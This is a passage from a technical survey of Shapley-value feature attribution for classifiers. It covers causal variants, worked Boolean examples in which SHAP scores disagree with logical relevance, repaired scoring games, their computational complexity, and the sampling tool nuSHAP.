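*On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* also considers global scores, which average a feature's score over all instances. Computing the interventional variant takes polynomial time for the same classifiers and distributions. The conditional variant, as the paper defines it, is always 0. For every coalition S, E[F | S] averages to E[F] over all instances, so each marginal contribution averages to 0.

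### Allowing only some orders

Another way to deal with dependence is to restrict the orders in which features can join. In 2019, Frye, Rowat and Feige proposed asymmetric Shapley values, which average the conditional marginal contributions only over orders in which every cause in a causal graph comes before its effects. The scores still add up to the same total, but interchangeable features can get different scores.

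In the six-row example, the classifier outputs X1. If X1 causes X2, X1 must come first in the order, and the scores are 1/2 for X1 and 0 for X2. If X2 causes X1, X2 must come first and gets 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6, which leaves 1/3 for X1. Both causal graphs fit the data equally well, so the data alone cannot determine the scores.

The restriction can make the computation much easier. *Beyond Shapley* (Companeetz, Cifuentes and Abriola, 2026) considers naive Bayes distributions in which X0 causes all the other features. X0 then always joins first, and its score is E[F | X0] − E[F]. Once X0 is known, the other features are independent, so their asymmetric scores are ordinary SHAP scores under a product distribution. Asymmetric scores for a class of classifiers under naive Bayes can therefore be computed in polynomial time exactly when SHAP scores for independent features can. This removes the difficulty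 of the partitioning example, because for the classifier that outputs X0, the asymmetric score of X0 is 1 − P(X0 = 1) if X0 = 1 in the instance, and all other scores are 0.

For other causal graphs, Companeetz and colleagues group the permitted feature orders by the set of features that come before the one being scored. All orders in a group give that feature the same marginal contribution. If the graph is a tree with arrows pointing away from the root, a feature's ancestors always come before it and its descendants always come after it, so the groups differ only in which of the remaining features come before it. A tree of depth h with l leaves has at most h^l + 1 groups.

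One experiment used Child, a standard test network, with some edges removed. There were 7.41 × 10^11 permitted orders but only about 2,003 groups per feature on average. Computing all the groups took less than a second. Averaging over 1,000 randomly drawn orders instead gave a mean relative error of about 8 per cent.

Grouping works well only if the tree has few leaves. In the naive Bayes graph, every feature except X0 is a leaf, and scoring one leaf puts each subset of the other leaves in its own group, so the number of groups is exponential. The direct argument for naive Bayes still gives a fast algorithm for suitable classifiers.

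Causal graphs can also change the worth of a coalition instead of the permitted orders. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (Witter, Parafita and colleagues, 2026) defines a coalition's worth as the expected outcome after an intervention sets the coalition's features to their values in the instance. The other features then respond to the intervention according to the causal graph, whereas in the interventional SHAP score they do not.

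If X1 influences the outcome only through X2, intervening on X1 makes no difference once X2 is fixed. Witter and colleagues therefore evaluate only irreducible coalitions, in which no feature is redundant in this way. Their algorithm computes exact Shapley values in time proportional to the number of these coalitions, up to polynomial factors, and also works for Banzhaf values.

When all d features influence the outcome, the number of irreducible coalitions ranges from about d to 2^d. If the outcome is the output of a classifier that takes every feature as a direct input, no feature can block another's influence, so all 2^d coalitions are irreducible and the method saves no computation.

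## Classifiers on which scores and logical relevance disagree

All the scores so far combine marginal contributions. Another way to explain a decision is to find feature values that force it, whatever the values of the other features. The two approaches can disagree about whether a feature matters, even if the scores are computed exactly and the features are independent.

### Sufficient reasons and relevance

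A set of features forces the decision if the classifier gives the same output on every input that agrees with the instance on these features. A sufficient reason is a set that forces the decision but stops doing so if we remove any of its features. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient reason, and irrelevant otherwise.

To find a sufficient reason, we can start with all the features and drop each one in turn if the remaining ones still force the decision. This takes polynomial time for decision trees. In its overview of earlier results, *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) reports that finding the sufficient reason with the fewest features is NP-hard even for trees.

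Suppose a lender accepts everyone who has a steady job (X1) or a guarantor (X2), and an applicant has a job but no guarantor. The classifier is X1 OR X2 and the instance is (1,0). The job alone forces acceptance, so {X1} is the only sufficient reason and X2 is irrelevant. Under the uniform distribution, the probability of acceptance is 3/4 if nothing is known, 1 if only X1 = 1 is known, 1/2 if only X2 = 0 is known, and 1 if both are known. The SHAP scores are

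X1: 1/2 × (1 − 3/4) + 1/2 × (1 − 1/2) = 3/8

X2: 1/2 × (1/2 − 3/4) + 1/2 × (1 − 1) = −1/8

An irrelevant feature can have a negative score instead of 0. For example, with F = X1 AND (X2 OR NOT X3) and the instance (1,1,1), X1 = 1 and X2 = 1 together force the output 1, and no sufficient reason contains X3, but the SHAP score of X3 is −1/12.

### A relevant feature with a score of zero

*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) constructs functions with more serious disagreements. One, here called G, has four features. If X3 = 0, it outputs X1 AND X2. If X3 = 1, it outputs X1 when X4 = 0 and X2 when X4 = 1.

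The classifier outputs 0 on the instance (0,0,1,1). Fixing X2 = 0 and either X1 = 0 or X4 = 1 forces this output, so the sufficient reasons are {X1, X2} and {X2, X4}, and only X3 is irrelevant. The table gives the expected output for all 16 coalitions under the uniform distribution.

| Known among X1 and X2 | Neither X3 nor X4 known | X3 known | X4 known | Both known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 3/8 | 1/2 | 3/8 | 1/2 |
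| X1 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| X2 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| X1 and X2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Learning X4 raises the expected output by 1/8 if only X1 is known and lowers it by 1/8 if only X2 is known. If X3 is known as well, the changes are 1/4 and −1/4. In all other cases, learning X4 changes nothing. The positive and negative contributions cancel between coalitions of equal size, so X4 has a score of 0 although it is relevant.

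Learning X3 raises the expected output by 1/8 if nothing else is known or if exactly one of X1, X2 and X4 is known, and by 1/4 if only X1 and X4 are known. The Shapley value weights coalitions of sizes 0, 1 and 2 by 1/4, 1/12 and 1/12, so X3 gets a score of 1/32 + 3/96 + 1/48 = 1/12 even though it is irrelevant. The scores of X1 and X2 are −1/8 and −1/3.

The contributions of X4 cancel because of a symmetry. X4 determines whether the classifier uses X1 or X2, which have the same value in the instance, so swapping X1 and X2 in a coalition reverses the sign of X4's contribution. Huang and Marques-Silva replace X1 and X2 with two copies of a larger function, which produces such examples for every even number of features from four up.

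In another of their functions, here called H, the irrelevant feature has the largest score in absolute value. H outputs 1 if X4 = 1 and exactly one of X1, X2 and X3 is 0. For the instance (1,1,1,1), the output is 0, and changing X1, X2 or X3 alone reverses it. The only sufficient reason is therefore {X1, X2, X3}, so X4 is irrelevant. X1, X2 and X3 each have a score of −23/192, or about −0.12, while X4 has 11/64, or about 0.17.

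In a Boolean classifier, a feature that forces the decision by itself cannot have a score of 0. If the decision is 1, the expected output is 1 in every coalition with this feature and below 1 in the empty coalition, so the feature's score is positive. With numerical outputs, such a feature can have a score of 0. *The Explanation Game* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025) describes a function of two features that always outputs 1 if X1 = 1. If X1 = 0, it can output −1/2 for X2 = 0 and 3/2 for X2 = 1. For the instance (1,1), X1 then has a score of 0 and X2 has a score of 1/4.

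### How common the disagreements are

In their earlier paper *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) checked all 65,536 Boolean functions of four variables on all 16 instances. The middle columns of the table show how many of these functions have at least one case of each kind.

| Disagreement | Functions | Share of functions | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
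| An irrelevant feature has a nonzero score | 65,320 | 99.67% | 781,696 |
| An irrelevant feature has a higher absolute score than a relevant one | 40,448 | 61.72% | 105,184 |
| A relevant feature has a score of 0 | 7,800 | 11.90% | 43,008 |
| A relevant feature has a score of 0 and an irrelevant one does not | 2,592 | 3.96% | 5,728 |

Wrong rankings are less common among instances than among functions. There are 1,048,576 pairs of a function and an instance, so the 105,184 cases in the second row affect at most about 10 per cent of them, and the cases in the last row affect at most about half a per cent.

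Huang and Marques-Silva also trained decision trees on six benchmark datasets with six to ten yes/no features. An irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for 3 to 59 per cent of the instances, depending on the dataset. In one case, two irrelevant features outranked six relevant ones. However, no relevant feature had a score of 0 in any of these trees.

The later constructions show that disagreements exist for larger numbers of features, but not that they are common. For ten features, the construction behind G guarantees that at least 65,534 of the 2^1024 functions have the disagreement in the last row.

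### Whether the scores mislead

Huang and Marques-Silva conclude that SHAP scores can mislead people into examining the wrong features, which they consider unacceptable in high-risk uses. In *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) call for reassessing the most significant conclusions in the many publications that rely on SHAP.

One can object that SHAP scores measure how the expected output changes as feature values become known, while sufficient reasons concern what the output must be. For X1 OR X2 and the instance (1,0), the SHAP scores are averages over four baselines. X2 gets a score of 0 from three of them and −1/2 from the fourth, (0,1), which represents an applicant with a guarantor but no job. Having no guarantor is a real disadvantage compared with that applicant, but it makes no difference once the lender knows that the applicant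 being scored has a job.

More generally, once a coalition forces the decision, adding another feature cannot change the expected output, so only coalitions that do not force the decision contribute to the scores. The examples do not violate the null-player axiom, because X2 does change the expected output.

The signs of the scores are also defensible. Having no guarantor lowers the probability of acceptance from 3/4 to 1/2 if nothing else is known, so X2 should have a negative score. In G, learning that X3 = 1 never lowers the expected output, so this value counts against the decision 0 and its score should be positive. Huang and Marques-Silva reply that an irrelevant feature is never necessary, either to keep the decision or to change it. This is true of X2, because adding a guarantor leaves the applicant accepted, and losing the job leads to rejection without any change to X2. But losing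 the job has this effect only because there is no guarantor. The value of X2 therefore makes the acceptance less secure, which is useful to know even though it did not change the outcome.

This defence does not apply to the ranking in H. X4 = 1 counts against the output 0, so the sign is right, but changing X4 cannot reverse the decision, whereas changing any one of the other features can. A user who ranks features by absolute score to decide what to change would start with the wrong one. In G, two opposite effects of X4 cancel to give a score of 0, so a user who reads the score as "no influence" would be mistaken. The scores are accurate averages in both cases, but they are a poor guide to what forces a decision or what would reverse it.

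Marques-Silva and colleagues attribute these problems to the choice of game, not to the Shapley value. The example G supports this view. Under the expected-value game, the normalized Banzhaf value is 3/32 for X3 and still 0 for X4, so replacing the Shapley value does not help. *Shapley Revisited* makes the related point that what the Shapley axioms mean for a database query depends on how one turns the query into a game.

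### A game about forcing the decision

The proposed repair defines a new game in which a set of features has value 1 if it forces the decision and 0 if it does not. A set that forces the decision still does so when more features are added, so every marginal contribution is 0 or 1 and contributions cannot cancel each other.

A feature's Shapley or Banzhaf value in this game is 0 exactly when the feature is irrelevant. If a feature belongs to a sufficient reason, it contributes 1 when it joins the rest of that reason. Conversely, if a feature contributes 1 to a set S, then S together with the feature forces the decision but S alone does not, so any sufficient reason inside the larger set contains the feature.

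For X1 OR X2 and the instance (1,0), the sets {X1} and {X1, X2} are worth 1 and the other two are worth 0, so the Shapley and Banzhaf values are both 1 for X1 and 0 for X2. In G, a set forces the decision if it contains X2 and at least one of X1 and X4. This has the same form as the lender's points rule, with X2 in place of the job, so the Shapley values are 2/3 for X2 and 1/6 each for X1 and X4.

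| Classifier and instance | Score | X1 | X2 | X3 | X4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 OR X2, (1,0) | SHAP | 3/8 | −1/8 | | |
| | Repaired, Shapley | 1 | 0 | | |
| | Repaired, Banzhaf | 1 | 0 | | |
| F, (1,1,1) | SHAP | 5/12 | 7/24 | −1/12 | |
| | Repaired, Shapley | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | |
| | Repaired, Banzhaf | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | |
| G, (0,0,1,1) | SHAP | −1/8 | −1/3 | 1/12 | 0 |
| | Repaired, Shapley | 1/6 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/6 |
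| | Repaired, Banzhaf | 1/4 | 3/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
| H, (1,1,1,1) | SHAP | −23/192 | −23/192 | −23/192 | 11/64 |
| | Repaired, Shapley | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| | Repaired, Banzhaf | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |

The repaired scores do not depend on the numbers assigned to the classes or, as long as every input is possible, on the input probabilities. But they contain less information. If X3 in F is a past default, its SHAP score shows that it counted against the applicant, while its repaired score is the same as that of a feature the lender never considers.

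The new game is also strict, because a single exception among a million inputs gives a set a value of zero. Bassan and colleagues note that sufficient reasons are commonly criticized for this rigidity and can become too large to be informative. An alternative is to require only that a set preserve the decision with a chosen probability, but finding a set from which no feature can be removed is then NP-hard, even for decision trees.

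The repair does not change the plain game if raising a feature from 0 to 1 never lowers the classifier's output and the classifier accepts the all-ones instance. When a set of features is fixed at 1, the output is lowest if all the others are 0, so the set forces the decision exactly when it is worth 1 in the plain game. The Shapley and Banzhaf values of database records, computed from lineages without negation, are therefore already scores of the repaired kind.

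### The cost of respecting relevance

SHAP scores take polynomial time to compute for deterministic and decomposable circuits, but deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-complete for the subclass of d-DNNFs. Huang and Marques-Silva point out that if a score is 0 exactly on irrelevant features, computing it also decides relevance, so no polynomial-time algorithm can compute it for these circuits unless P = NP. The argument applies to every score with this property, whether or not it comes from a game. It also rules out an FPRAS unless NP = RP, as it does for threshold classifiers with large weights.

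*Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) likewise concludes that the replacement games it proposes are at least as hard to compute as the earlier ones. Létoffé and colleagues report that no polynomial-time algorithm is known for computing the repaired scores exactly, and they describe the problem as open.

For decision trees, an OR-substitution shows that no such algorithm exists unless P = NP, even though deciding relevance is easy. The substitution replaces a feature X with ℓ copies, each with the value that X has in the instance. Wherever the original tree tests X, the new tree tests the first copy. If that copy has the instance's value, the new tree continues with the original branch for that value. If not, it tests the remaining copies. If they all differ from the instance too, it follows the other original branch. If any of them matches the instance, it stops at a leaf with the instance's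 decision.

Fixing any one copy of X in the new tree changes which sets force the decision in the same way that fixing X did in the old tree. This is an OR-substitution in the repaired game, so the reduction of Kara and colleagues recovers the number of forcing sets of each size from the Shapley values. The smallest size with at least one forcing set is the size of the smallest sufficient reason, which is NP-hard to find. For Banzhaf values, we also add a test of a fresh feature at the root, with a leaf for the opposite decision on one side. The fresh feature's Banzhaf value is the number of sets that force the decision in the tree below it.

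Computing the repaired scores exactly is feasible for threshold classifiers with moderate whole-number weights. For an accepted instance, let each feature's new weight be the amount by which changing that feature would lower the total, or 0 if the change would not lower the total. A set forces acceptance if the new weights of the features outside it add up to no more than the surplus over the quota. The repaired game is therefore a weighted voting game, and the table of partial sums gives its Shapley and Banzhaf values.

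For example, an applicant with a job, a guarantor and a past default has 3 points under the lender's rule, exactly the quota. The new weights are 2, 1 and 0, and a set needs a weight of 3 to force acceptance. The scores are therefore 1/2, 1/2 and 0, the same as for F in the table. If the weights have many digits, deciding relevance is NP-complete, by the earlier reduction from subset sums.

The repaired scores are also feasible to compute for deterministic and decomposable circuits if raising a feature never lowers the output. If such a circuit accepts the instance, features with the value 0 are irrelevant, so we fix them at 0. The values of the remaining features in the plain game on the resulting circuit are their repaired scores. For a rejected instance, we swap 0 and 1.

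### A graded game for decision trees

The repaired game gives the same value to every set of features that does not force the decision, even if some come much closer to forcing it than others. *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index* (Huang, Létoffé and Marques-Silva, 2025) therefore proposes a graded version. It uses contrastive reasons, which are sets of features whose values we can change to reverse the decision, and which lose this property if we remove any feature. A feature is relevant if and only if it belongs to at least one contrastive reason.

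Fixing one feature of a contrastive reason blocks that way of reversing the decision. In the graded game, a set is worth the share of contrastive reasons that it blocks, if all features are Boolean. For features with more values, each reason also has a weight, the number of inputs that reverse the decision through it. All members of a contrastive reason Y have interchangeable roles, so if there are N such reasons, the scores of feature j are

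Shapley(j) = 1/N × Σ 1/|Y|

Banzhaf(j) = 1/N × Σ 1/2^(|Y|−1)

where both sums run over the contrastive reasons that contain j.

In G, changing X2 alone reverses the decision, as does changing X1 and X4 together, so the contrastive reasons are {X2} and {X1, X4}. Under both the Shapley and Banzhaf values, X2 therefore gets 1/2, X1 and X4 get 1/4 each, and X3 gets 0. X2's score is now twice that of X1, whereas its Shapley value in the 0/1 game was four times that of X1. For X1 OR X2 and the instance (1,0), the graded scores are again 1 and 0.

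For a decision tree, each leaf with the opposite output yields one candidate contrastive reason, the set of features on which its path disagrees with the instance. The contrastive reasons are the candidates that contain no other candidate, so the scores can be computed in polynomial time. Other classifiers can have exponentially many contrastive reasons. In experiments by Huang and colleagues, computing the scores for boosted trees trained on the Vehicle dataset took several hundred thousand times as long as computing SHAP scores. For single trees, the scores were faster to compute than SHAP scores, but the comparison used a general-purpose SHAP method instead of TreeSHAP.

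### Estimates from a sample

For larger classifiers, Marques-Silva and colleagues estimate the Shapley values of the 0/1 game by sampling random orders of the features. Their program, nuSHAP, always gives an irrelevant feature a score of 0, because adding that feature never changes the game's value. A relevant feature whose exact Shapley value is very small may also get a score of 0.

nuSHAP avoids reasoning about the classifier itself by using only a sample of inputs and their classes. It treats a set of features as forcing the decision if every sampled input that matches the instance on those features also has the same class as the instance. Checking this takes one pass over the sample, but the guarantee then applies only to relevance within the sample.

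For the example function F, scores computed from a sample can disagree with relevance in the full function. Suppose the instance is (1,1,1) and the only rejected input in the sample is (0,1,0). Fixing either X1 or X3 at 1 excludes that input, so X1 and X3 get 1/2 each and X2 gets 0. In the full function, X2 is relevant and X3 is not.

Létoffé and colleagues report the following average running times in seconds, with both programs using the same samples.

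| Dataset | Features | SHAP | nuSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| corral | 6 | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| adult | 14 | 3.4 | 1.9 |
| spambase | 57 | 0.5 | 2.7 |
| coil2000 | 85 | 28.2 | 1.7 |
| dna | 180 | 23.0 | 4.5 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 784 | 281.3 | 48.9 |

They also compared the top five features in the two rankings, using an overlap measure that ranges from 0 to 1. They reported "essentially no correlation", although their figures vary by dataset. The mean overlap was 0 for MNIST and 0.05 for coil2000, but 0.84 for iris, which has four features, and 0.70 for mux6, which has six.
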